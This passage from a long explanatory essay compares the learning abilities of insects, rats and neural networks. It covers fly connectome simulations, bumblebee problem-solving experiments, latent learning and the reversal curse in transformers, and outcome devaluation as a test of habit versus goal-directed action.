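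This work is the usual basis for the claim that one neuron equals a deep network of about a thousand units. By that ratio, a bee would have the equivalent of a billion units. But the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the kind of unit used. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed a unit with a slowly fading internal memory, and it matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or under eight per synapse. Both studies also aimed to imitate the neuron to the millisecond, and a brain may not need that precision. Conversely, it would probably take many neurons to reproduce the exact multiplications and additions of one artificial unit.

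Other considerations suggest that a synapse is worth fewer parameters. In a network, a single weight sets the whole connection from one unit to another, whereas a neuron in the fly often contacts the same partner at many synapses. The fly's 50 million synapses make up only about 2.7 million connections of five synapses or more, so by this count the fly is not much bigger than the Atari player. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in the hippocampus of a rat and concluded that they come in about 26 distinguishable strengths, so each can store about 4.7 bits of information (2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26). That is close to the 4 bits to which engineers often round each of a trained network's parameters, usually with little loss of performance.

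Synapses also change continually. A synapse that has just been active may become stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second and then recover. Experience can alter its strength for much longer, and over days and weeks some synapses disappear while others form. A language model keeps track of a conversation in its temporary activity while its parameters stay fixed, but the brain seems to use its synapses partly for that kind of short-term record. A synapse therefore does more than a parameter does, and nobody knows how many parameters it would take to match one.

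So one synapse could plausibly be equivalent to less than one parameter or more than ten. That range is far too wide to place a large network between a mouse and a dog with any confidence, but the network would be level with an insect only if a synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters.

Neuron counts are also a poor guide to ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Any case for grouping neural networks with insects must therefore rest on what the two can do. What networks gain when engineers enlarge them is a separate question, on which there is direct evidence.

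### Simulated flies

Researchers can use the fly's wiring diagram to test directly how much of an insect's behaviour follows from a fixed set of connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation in 2024. Each of its roughly 127,000 neurons adds up its inputs as charge, which gradually leaks away, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and each neuron excites or inhibits its partners depending on which chemical it is predicted to release. All the neurons have the same settings, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the effect per synapse, to fit the fly.

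The researchers then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. Activity spread to the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Activating the neurons that detect bitter tastes suppressed this response. The researchers also used the simulation to predict which neurons in between are necessary for feeding. When they switched these neurons on or off in living flies, most of the predictions held. The model also correctly predicted part of the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when they are touched.

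Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network that simulates 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, connected as they are in the fly. They set the 734 parameters that the wiring didn't determine by gradient descent, training the network to detect movement in video. Although they gave it no recordings of neural activity, the simulated cells responded to light, dark and direction of movement much as the fly's own cells had in 26 earlier studies.

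In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. But a handful of output neurons only switched on movement routines that engineers had prepared separately, so the simulated brain selected actions without computing the leg movements. The neurons that coordinate a fly's legs are mostly in the nerve cord, outside the brain. In 2025 a team led from the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, which has about 166,000 neurons.

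These simulations lack features that matter to the stimulus-response question. The synapses in Shiu's model never change, so it can't learn. It also leaves out hunger and most of the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons work at once. Unlike a living brain, which is always active, the model does nothing until somebody stimulates it. A fixed wiring diagram with identical simple neurons reproduces feeding and grooming well, but the researchers chose these responses because they are close to reflexes, so it would be circular to conclude that flies have nothing but reflexes. The model's success does suggest that a neuron doesn't need to be as complex as a seven-layer network to produce responses of this kind.

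### The bumblebee and the ball

"Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees", published in *Science* in June 2026 by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues at Finnish universities, is the strongest recent challenge to the idea that insects only respond to stimuli. They modelled it on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's studies of chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. Köhler hung bananas out of reach. According to Piramide Informativa's *Los abejorros también usan herramientas de forma intuitiva como los humanos* (2026), a reprint of an El País article, the chimpanzee Sultán first failed to reach the fruit by jumping, then stacked several boxes and climbed them to get it.

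*Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, by Prisco, describes the bees' version, which took place in a round arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high. A bumblebee could walk in it but not fly, and could not quite reach the ceiling from the floor. A blue ring that the bees had learned to associate with sugar water was on the ceiling above one of four pits. A bee could reach the ring by rolling a small foam ball into that pit and climbing onto the ball. Each bee had one test of at most 15 minutes, so it could not have learned the solution from an earlier success.

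The bees were in three groups. The first had experience with both the flower and the ball, the second with only the flower, and the third with neither. About three-quarters of the first group solved the problem, compared with 2 of the 42 bees in the other two groups. Loukola said in Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent.

This result alone would not prove much, because bumblebees roll balls without any reward, apparently for fun. A playful bee might happen to push the ball under the flower and then use it, or a bee might head for the blue ring while still holding the ball. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*, Loukola conceded that the bees in the first experiment might have understood nothing and succeeded by chance.

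In the second experiment, the team therefore used a barrier to block the view of the flower from the ball's starting point. A bee had to find the flower, go to the ball, bring it through a small opening, get it into the pit and climb on. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees, or 73 per cent, succeeded. In a harder version, the ball had to pass through several compartments, and the team also tested some bees with no flower there to see how often the ball would still reach the end.

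In the third experiment, the bee first saw the flower in one of two compartments. The ball started midway between them, where the bee could see into neither, and the trial ended when the bee had rolled it into one of them. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 23 of 30 bees took the ball to the correct side, and that 16 of those 23 did so without trying the wrong side first. If 30 bees chose at random, an average of 15 would choose correctly, and 23 or more would do so in only about one in 380 such experiments.

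The flower was out of sight when these bees began to move the ball. If they had only been responding to a present stimulus, they would have gone to each side equally often, unless something else, such as a smell, gave the correct side away. The bees must have kept some record of where the flower was.

### What the bees had been taught

How far the bees' behavior went beyond memory depends on how they were trained, and public accounts of the training conflict. In the University of Oulu's press release, *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore said that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". Refractor went further and said that the bees had never encountered the ball before the test.

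The researchers' own data record, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), contradicts this. It lists three kinds of experience that the bees received before the test, depending on their group: with the flower, with the movable ball, and with "a combined interaction where bees displaced the ball to access reward". According to Prisco, in that last stage the experimenters put the ball on top of the flower while the flower was still on the floor, and the bees learned to push the ball off to get the sugar.

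The successful group had learned that the flower gave sugar, that the ball was harmless and could move, and that pushing the ball could lead to sugar. The second group had learned only about the flower, and the third had learned none of this. Bhambore accurately told El País that nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball in a particular direction or to use it as a tool, but the broader statement in the press release is misleading at best.

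The difference matters because the groups differed in two ways at once. Loukola thinks the untrained bees failed because they feared a strange object, and because the group that had never met the flower had no reason to care about blue. In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Nichola Raihani, who has written a book on animal intelligence, offers a rival explanation. She notes that the bees succeeded only if they had earlier moved the ball to get food. She suspects that their success depended entirely on a learned association between the two, and that bees can't reason their way to the solution without it.

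The comparison between groups can't distinguish Loukola's explanation from Raihani's, but adding a fourth group could have. Its bees would have known the flower and been used to the ball, but never received sugar for moving it. If they had done as well as the first group, Loukola's explanation would hold up. If they had ignored the ball, Raihani's would look much more plausible.

Raihani's association explains why the bees pushed the ball at all, but not where they took it. In training, a bee succeeded by pushing the ball away from the flower, and presumably any direction worked, but in the test it had to bring the ball to the flower. A bee that just repeated the rewarded push would have had no reason to prefer the correct compartment. Raihani herself finds the hidden-flower experiments hard to dismiss.

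An explanation between hers and Loukola's is that a bee might remember where the flower was and head towards it, pushing the ball along because doing so had been rewarded before. That would count as a success in the choice experiment, because the trial ended as soon as the ball entered a compartment and the bee never had to climb on it. The bees could also refresh their memories by inspecting the two sides. The data include how often each bee did this and which side it inspected last before moving the ball. The barrier experiment fits this explanation less well, since the bees there had to get the ball into the pit and climb on it. Even so, a bee that was already trying to reach the flower might climb over whatever lay beneath it.

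That account still goes beyond stimulus-response learning, because the bee must remember places and combine that memory with a learned action in a new situation. But the bee would not have to foresee that the ball would serve as a step. Loukola claims the bees did foresee this when he says that they needed "to kind of understand the physics of the task".

Other scientists who commented on the work disagree in much the same way. James Nieh, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, told Prisco that the bees can remember a hidden goal and manipulate an object in relation to it, which is about as much as the experiments establish. Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London, compared them to a person who sees a lamp that needs a new bulb and fetches a ladder from another room. He thinks this requires some understanding of the task. The ecologist Ignasi Bartomeus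 told El País that nobody should be surprised if bumblebees plan, though they probably do it by different processes from ours.

The experimenters have not yet tested whether the bees can tell an object that would work from one that would not. Bhambore said in Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that the team wants to test this next. If a bee chose a firm ball over one that collapsed, before it had climbed on either, that would be much better evidence of foresight. The researchers also call the bees' behaviour goal-directed. In the strict sense, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on the present value of its outcome, and nobody made the sugar worthless to see whether the bees would stop.

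Bhambore also said that a very few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower that way, which the experiment's rules counted as failure. The team left this out of the paper. It is only an anecdote, but it fits better with the bees trying to reach the flower than with them repeating a trained push.

In 2017 Chittka's group, which then included Loukola, trained bumblebees to move a small ball to a goal for a reward. QMUL's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* quotes Chittka as saying that this put "the final nail in the coffin" of the idea that small brains limit insects to simple learning. He was premature, because those bees had received sugar for the action that impressed people. The 2026 experiments are better evidence because the bees had to take the ball somewhere they had not been trained to take it.

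The experiment shows that some abilities need far fewer neurons than people had assumed. Loukola went further and told *Scientific American* that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive abilities, which one experiment on one species can't establish. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a bumblebee fewer than a million, according to RexMolón's *Inteligencia de los abejorros*, a report on a November 2026 article in *Science* by Chittka and the neuroscientist Stanley Heinze. Chittka and Heinze ask which organisation of neurons is sufficient for intelligent behaviour. Partial answers already exist for some apparently abstract tasks.

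### "Same" and "different"

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that honeybees could learn to choose whatever matched something they had just seen. A bee flew past a blue or yellow sample as it entered a Y-shaped maze, then reached a fork with blue on one arm and yellow on the other. It found sugar behind the colour that matched the sample. The sample changed between blue and yellow from one series of visits to another, so neither colour was always correct.

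Once the bees had learned this, the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, vertical or horizontal. The bees had never received sugar for choosing between stripes in this maze, yet they chose the matching pattern well above chance. Bees that had learned to match smells then matched colours too. Another group learned the opposite task, where sugar lay behind whatever differed from the sample, and they also applied the rule to new stimuli.

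A link from blue to approaching can't explain this, because blue was the correct choice after one sample and the wrong choice after the other. Nor can any such link explain how the bees knew what to do with stripes. Giurfa and colleagues concluded that honeybees can form the concepts of sameness and difference, which many researchers had thought only primates and other animals with large brains could form.

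Alex Cope and colleagues found a much simpler way to get the same result. In 2018 they published a network based on the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain that are important for learning. It makes use of a common property of neurons, which is that they respond less to something they have just responded to. Suppose that a fresh colour produces a response of 100 in the model and a recently seen one produces 60. After a blue sample, the blue arm then gives 60 and the yellow arm gives 100. After a yellow sample the numbers are reversed. The rule "take the arm with the weaker response" picks the match every time, and "take the stronger" picks the odd one out. (The figures are only an illustration.)

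The network can learn either rule from reward by adjusting a few connections. Both rules depend only on the strength of the response, so they work immediately for stripes, smells or anything else that leaves the neurons less responsive. The model learned about as fast as real bees and reached similar scores. It represents sameness only as this drop in response.

Several experiments suggest that bees can distinguish between small numbers of items. Vera Vasas and Chittka showed in 2019 that a network of only four model neurons could do this, provided that it inspected the items one after another at close range, much as bees do. Inspecting them this way turns the items into a series of changes in brightness, so the neurons only have to add up the changes.

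These models prove that the tests don't require abstract thought, but not that bees pass them the same way. Some evidence suggests that bees do more. In 2005 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues had honeybees fly past two different samples on their way to the fork. The bees could learn to use the sample in one position and ignore the other. Both patterns were familiar by the time the bees reached the fork, so familiarity alone did not identify the right one. The simple model could still explain this result if the response to the earlier sample had recovered more by then, and the bees had learned to prefer one degree of recovery to the other. Ruling this out would require varying the timing so that the more recent sample was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

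A simple mechanism is also not necessarily a stimulus-response link. In the matching task, the sample is gone by the time the bee chooses, and Cope's network succeeds because it retains a trace of the sample in the form of a weakened response. Calling that weakened response a stimulus, and the choice a response to it, stretches the word "stimulus" as Thorndike did when he let it cover thoughts.

When researchers find a simple way to pass a test, passing it becomes weaker evidence of thought in any animal or machine. A dog that hears an unfamiliar name and fetches the one unfamiliar toy may be choosing it only because it is new, and a child who passes a matching test may also be relying on novelty. If people explain the bee's success by familiarity but treat the dog's success on the same kind of task as a sign of thought, they are assuming the difference between the animals that the test was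 meant to detect.

The same applies to neural networks, since Cope's model is itself a small one that learns by reward. If choosing matching stripes shows that honeybees have a concept of sameness, then the model has one too, unless bees can do something further that it can't. Someone could deny the model the concept because its mechanism is known and simple, but the unknown mechanism in a bee or a dog may be just as simple.

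## Latent learning: knowledge that earned no reward

Latent learning means learning something that serves no present goal but can be used for a later one. Someone who passes a pharmacy every day on her way to work and goes straight there the first time she needs medicine has learned its location latently. A pure stimulus-response learner couldn't do this, because walking past a pharmacy brings no feedback. Experiments showed that rats can do something similar, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave neural networks tests modelled on those experiments.

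### Rats that explored for nothing

Hugh Blodgett published the first of these experiments in 1929. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze of T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. Two other groups found no food for the first few days and improved very little. After they found food there, their errors soon dropped to about the first group's level. One or two meals could hardly have strengthened the right turn at every junction, so the rats had probably learned the layout during the unrewarded runs. Edward Tolman, who had taught Blodgett at Berkeley, got much the same result with Charles Honzik in a maze of 14 junctions, where food first appeared on the eleventh day.

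Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt tried a simpler version around 1940. Their Y-shaped maze had food in one arm and water in the other, and the rats explored it when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When the experimenters later made them hungry or thirsty, the rats tended to go to the arm with what they needed.

In D. A. Macfarlane's 1930 experiment, as Balkenius describes it, rats learned to swim through a flooded maze to food on a platform. Macfarlane then drained the maze, and the rats ran to the platform with almost no errors. They could not have learned a chain of swimming movements, each triggered by the sight of a certain spot. This wasn't latent learning, since food had rewarded every successful swim, and a stimulus-response theorist could answer that the response was "enter the left alley", however the legs moved. In another experiment, Macfarlane trained rats to find food in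 one arm of a T-shaped maze and then rotated the maze 180 degrees. The rats made the opposite turn from the one they had practised, returning to where the food had been.

In 1948 Tolman gathered several such results in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He wrote that stimulus-response theorists treated the brain as a telephone switchboard that connects calls from the senses to messages for the muscles. He thought it was more like a map control room, in which the animal turns its impressions into a tentative map of routes and places. His best-known evidence came from an experiment in which he and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. More rats chose a path pointing towards the food than any other. But a lamp near the food had given them something to head for, and Kim reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive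 maps* that several later studies failed to repeat the result.

It is also unclear what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he meant it as a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, not as a picture in the rat's head. Two psychologists of the time, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, granted that his experiments posed a problem for stimulus-response theorists but found his alternative obscure. Edwin Guthrie had complained earlier that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", because it didn't explain how knowing the maze leads the rat to take one turn rather than another.

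### What the stimulus-response theorists replied

Tolman's main opponent was Clark Hull, who advised psychologists to regard animals as robots to avoid reading human thoughts into them. In Hull's theory, a link between a stimulus and a response grows stronger when the response reduces a drive such as hunger (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). Blodgett's rats seemed to have learned without any such reduction.

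One reply was that the rats had received small rewards even without food. Each run ended with the experimenter lifting the rat out of the maze, which it may have welcomed. Stimulus-response links would then have formed slowly, and the food would only have given the rats a reason to use them. Another possibility is that the unrewarded runs merely got the rats used to being shut in a maze.

An experiment by Karn and Munn bears on both replies. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) describe it in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. Getting used to confinement without exploring the maze did not help two groups of rats later. Rats that explored and left the maze from any point learned faster once there was food, and rats whose exploration always ended at the empty goal learned faster still. The last group's advantage fits the idea that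 leaving the maze was a reward, but that idea can't explain why the rats that left from any point also benefited. Exploring may be a pleasure in itself, but that pleasure would have rewarded wrong turns as much as right ones.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and objected that they wrongly present these experiments as proof that learning needs no reward and that no behaviourist theory could explain them. His objection is reasonable, since nobody can show that a rat received no reward of any kind. Hull's later theory also had a separate term for incentive, by which a better reward could improve performance at once. But a rat at the first junction can't see the food at the far end, so the incentive has to depend on some trace of what it found there before. Hull and Spence proposed that this trace consisted of small anticipatory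 responses, such as licking, which spread backwards through the maze. This may well account for Blodgett's results, but a rat that keeps a trace of the food is not a stimulus-response learner in Thorndike's strict sense.

The theorists also had a good result. In 1946 Spence and Lippitt put thirsty rats in the Y-shaped maze and made them visit both arms, so that they came across the food while looking for water. When the rats were later hungry but not thirsty, they still ran to the water. Other experiments of this kind gave mixed results. Tolman could accommodate them because he had listed strong motivation among the causes of a narrow map, along with brain damage, too few landmarks and too much repetition of one path.

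Both sides then spent years trying to find out whether rats naturally learn places or turns. In a plus-shaped maze, a rat might always start from the north arm and find food in the west. If it later starts from the south, repeating its usual turn takes it east, and returning to the same place takes it west. Goodman reports that rats tend to go to the place after a little training and to repeat the turn after a lot. They also favour the turn when the room has few landmarks or when they are under stress. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in the 1950s that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. Stimulus-response learning therefore describes part of what rats do, and a fairly large part when they are well practised.

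### A network agent that learns an empty maze

The simplest model-free agent would fail Blodgett's test. In temporal-difference learning, an unrewarded run through a new maze gives a reward of 0 at every step. If the stored values also start at 0, every prediction error is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the run.

The agent that Menezes and colleagues simulated doesn't have this problem, because it predicts places separately from rewards. For each place s it learns M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each place s′ in the future, with later visits counting for less. It learns these numbers by a temporal-difference rule in which arriving at s′ takes the part of the reward. The value of a place is then

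V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′ and the sum runs over all places. (The full version keeps separate numbers for each action.)

For example, an agent might always walk a corridor of three squares from A to B to C, with each step of delay multiplying the weight of a visit by 0.9. Starting from A, it can learn to expect 1 discounted visit to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C without any reward. If it later finds a reward of 5 at C, it can calculate the value of A as 0.81 × 5, or 4.05, without walking the corridor again.

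Menezes and colleagues used deep networks to learn the expected visits, and gave the agent 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 with a reward at the goal. One of their mazes resembled Tolman's and had 14 junctions. Once the reward appeared, the agent reached the goal sooner and more reliably than an agent rewarded from the first trial. As with Karn and Munn's rats, exploration helped most when it ended at the future goal.

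So a network that learns by gradual error correction can learn latently, as long as its training includes predicting something besides reward. This agent learns to predict where its own usual movements lead. That is less than a full world model, because the predictions become unreliable if the agent starts to behave differently.

### Who taught Aristotle?

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that in most cases AI systems don't learn much latently. This may be surprising for language models, whose first stage of training has them predict every token of a text without any reward.

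Lampinen and colleagues begin with the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can complete that sentence, but it usually fails when asked who directed the film. Lampinen's group illustrates the problem with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". They predict the following results for a model trained on this sentence but never on its reverse.

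| | "Who did Plato teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is in the input | Correct | Correct |
| The input holds only the question | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model has stored the fact and can reverse such a fact when it is in the input, but it does not put the two together. More generally, let x be some material, t a task, and f(x, t) the correct answer. The model trains on x with task t. It is then tested without x on another task, t′, which it can do whenever x is in its input. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on f(x, t) will not usually enable the model to produce f(x, t′).

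The way the model is trained makes the failure less surprising. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" corrects the model's prediction of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". The model never has to predict "Plato" from "Aristotle", so there is no error for gradient descent to reduce. People have a mild form of the same problem, since they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

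Large language models have already read facts about Plato stated in both directions, so Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, from scratch on invented material. One data set had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its reverse, so that "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The network trained on all 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 of the reversed ones, or about 990 reversals of each relation. That should have been ample practice, but the network scored close to zero on the 200 reversals that the researchers had held back.

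A second data set contained 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with their coded equivalents. The network was trained on the definition of each codebook and many messages that used it. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in a coded message. Given the name of such a codebook, the network could reproduce the definition, including the unused pairs. It could also encode messages with those pairs when the definition was in its input. But given only the name, it again scored close to zero at encoding messages made up of those pairs.

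The third test used mazes, as the original rat experiments did. Each maze had 20 objects in its rooms. In training, the agent had to go to 15 of them on command, and it passed the other 5 many times without ever being sent to them. Some agents were trained by reinforcement learning on 3,072 mazes, and others by imitation of the best routes through 100 smaller ones. The networks also had to reconstruct what they observed, so they couldn't ignore the unused objects. Both kinds of agent did far worse when sent to those 5 objects than to the 15, but they still succeeded sometimes, because an agent can find an object by wandering.

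### Putting the past back into the input

Since the networks could make these inferences from material in their input, Lampinen and colleagues placed a relevant document or episode from training before the question, usually among several irrelevant ones. The network then did very well on the held-back reversals and the unused code pairs. It also improved significantly in the mazes, but its scores on the unused objects stayed well below those on the trained ones. Following a long route to a new goal is presumably harder than reversing one sentence.

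The gain did not come from more text. Training on bigger batches without retrieval made no notable difference, and retrieving only irrelevant documents gave no improvement.

The network also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Some of the original training examples contained both a statement and its reverse, or both a definition and a coded message. When trained without these examples, the network with retrieval scored only about 12 per cent on the held-back reversals and 6 per cent on the unused code pairs. A reinforcement learning agent failed in a similar way when each training episode had only one goal, because it never had a chance to use what it had seen on the way to an earlier goal in the same maze.

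The biggest reservation about these results is that the researchers used an oracle to retrieve memories for the network. This software had information about which documents were relevant and always included at least one. In the imitation mazes, it also chose past routes that started at or near the agent's current position. A real memory system has to find the right episode without this help. That may be easy for a question about Aristotle, since a search for his name would turn up the sentence, but a maze may offer no such word to search for. The experiments therefore show what a network could do when given the right memory, but leave open whether it can learn to find that memory.

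### The hippocampus

Lampinen and colleagues compare their two-part system to the brain. In 1995, Bruce McNaughton, Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland, who also worked on the 2025 paper, proposed that mammals have complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores particular experiences, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. The original argument for two systems was that a network that learns something new quickly tends to overwrite what it knew before. The hippocampus could hold new experiences and replay them to the neocortex a little at a time.

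The 2025 experiments suggest that stored episodes have a further advantage because they keep details that were irrelevant at the time but may be useful later. Slow learning, by contrast, may tie knowledge to the task in which the animal learned it. In this comparison, the network's parameters correspond to the neocortex and retrieval to the hippocampus.

Brain research gives the comparison some support. Goodman reports that learning places depends mainly on the hippocampus, while learning turns depends on part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. In 1968 Kimble and Greene found no latent learning in rats with damage to the hippocampus. But in 1982 Kimble and two other colleagues did find it in such rats, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that some forms of latent learning don't need the hippocampus. The hippocampus also works even when nothing prompts a memory, replaying experiences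 during rest, which could prepare an animal for goals it doesn't yet have.

Engineers can do something similar by generating the reversed statements in advance and training on them. The network can then answer without retrieving anything, but somebody has to guess which questions will come up.

### Cases where the networks succeed

Networks sometimes combine facts from separate training documents. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model learned from some documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and from others that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told to answer as Latent AI's chatbot, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations from the company to the chatbot to German might be enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

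They found the same effect in a fourth data set, about a hierarchy of invented categories. A network that has never read that eagles have wings may still choose "wings" because eagles are associated with birds and birds with wings. When such cues were strong, the network did fairly well even on reversals, but its performance fell when the researchers chose wrong answers that were just as strongly associated with the subject. Retrieval helped only modestly, probably because the documents had few examples from which the network could learn to use it.

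This reply is reasonable but somewhat hard to disprove, because almost any success could be attributed to associations after the fact. Even if it is right, an association between a company and a language is not a stimulus-response link, so networks that make such inferences use more than stimulus-response links.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that the reversed fact is not entirely missing. It reports that language models can recognise reversed answers that they can't produce, and that letting a model think before it answers can reduce the problem. This is probably because a model that writes down facts about philosophers and their pupils may produce "Plato taught Aristotle", which then becomes part of its input. The model can therefore supply some of the information that the oracle would, but only facts it manages to recall.

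Changing the training can also reduce the reversal curse, though perhaps not in the way one would hope. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained networks to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence instead of always predicting the next token. Accuracy on Lampinen and colleagues' reversals rose from near zero to 100 per cent. It reached 86 per cent on invented celebrities and 60 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. A related method for ordinary language models achieved 99.5, 45 and 17 per cent on the same three tests.

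The researchers then repeated the training without ever blanking out the first name in a sentence, so the network never had to work it out from the rest. Accuracy fell to 0 on all three data sets. Filling in the first name is direct practice for the reversed question, so the improvement did not come from latent learning. Inside the networks, the activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and a simple statistical test found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries. Their test could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated connection may exist.

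### What kind of learner this is

The evidence suggests that a network's parameters store both particular facts and general skills. The facts are stored as answers to particular cues. The network can produce a fact when the cue resembles those it trained on, and it can follow associations from one fact to another, but it is poor at using a fact for a task that training never connected with it. The general skills, such as reversing a statement or applying a code, work on whatever is in the input, including a codebook the network has never seen.

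The stored facts are somewhat like stimulus-response links, since even reciting the codebook could be a long trained response to its name. But the general skills can't be such links, because a link from a symbol to its code would be useless with a new codebook, where the same symbol has a different code.

The maze result also doesn't clearly put networks below rats. The network agents passed the unused objects only while heading for another object. Blodgett's rats had no food to run to, so the agents were more like the thirsty rats of 1946, which came across food while looking for water and later failed to go back for it.

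## Goal-directed action: whether behaviour follows the value of its outcome

Latent learning shows that an animal has learned something about its surroundings, but not that it acts to get an outcome it expects. A rat that knows its way around a maze may still run through it out of habit. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal performs it because it expects a certain outcome and currently values that outcome. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers, whatever the outcome is now worth. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes a habit as a link from a stimulus to a response, which is essentially Thorndike's idea. A test that separates goal-directed actions from habits therefore also tests for stimulus-response learning in the strict sense.

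Goal-directed action and habit are hard to tell apart as long as the outcome keeps its value. Someone who buys chocolate from the same machine every afternoon may want the chocolate or may just be following a routine. If she becomes allergic to chocolate and still catches herself putting in the coins, she was probably following a routine. Outcome devaluation creates the same situation in the laboratory.

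### The rats that went off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever food and the others an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the rats ate the food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and that they ate less of the food after several such pairings.

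Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had learned to press the same lever, eaten the same two foods and fallen ill, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Since a pure stimulus-response learner would have gone on pressing, the rats must have stored some information about which food the lever produced.

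Even so, a rat made ill after eating a food may not immediately work less for it. Balleine and Dickinson found in the 1990s that after a single bout of illness, only rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed less for it. Rescorla found a reduction without any further tasting. The 2005 experiments suggest that both results may be right, depending on how close the action is to the food. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. After one bout of illness, they did less of the last action but just as much of the first. Rats that had tasted the sugar again since their illness did less of the first action too. A rat apparently has to discover that it now dislikes the sugar before the dislike affects actions further from the food.

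### Practice and habit

More training can change the result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Christopher Adams's finding that rats with moderate training pressed less after devaluation, whereas rats with much more training did not. These overtrained rats would have refused the food if offered it, yet they kept working for it, as a stimulus-response link predicts.

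But the amount of practice does not by itself determine whether a habit forms. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when a rat can press freely for a long stretch. His group also trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses the rats were still sensitive to devaluation. Only about half of the tones in that procedure brought any food. When every tone did, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that habits form when an animal no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

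The same animal can also show both habitual and goal-directed behaviour. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice with extended training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but licked less and checked the food tray less. Bouton adds that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the animal had kept its knowledge of the outcome.

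Researchers have struggled to show the same effect of practice in people. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one or three days to press keys for two money rewards, then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habit than one. Most students adjusted their behaviour, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed two earlier experiments in which many people had kept pressing for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and found that these people tended to be the ones who still liked the food. An action that continues after devaluation is therefore evidence of habit only if the outcome has lost its value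 for that individual.

### What each learner calculates

Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning offer a formal version of the distinction. When the reward comes straight after the action, a model-free learner corrects its stored value for that action by

Q(press) ← Q(press) + k[r − Q(press)]

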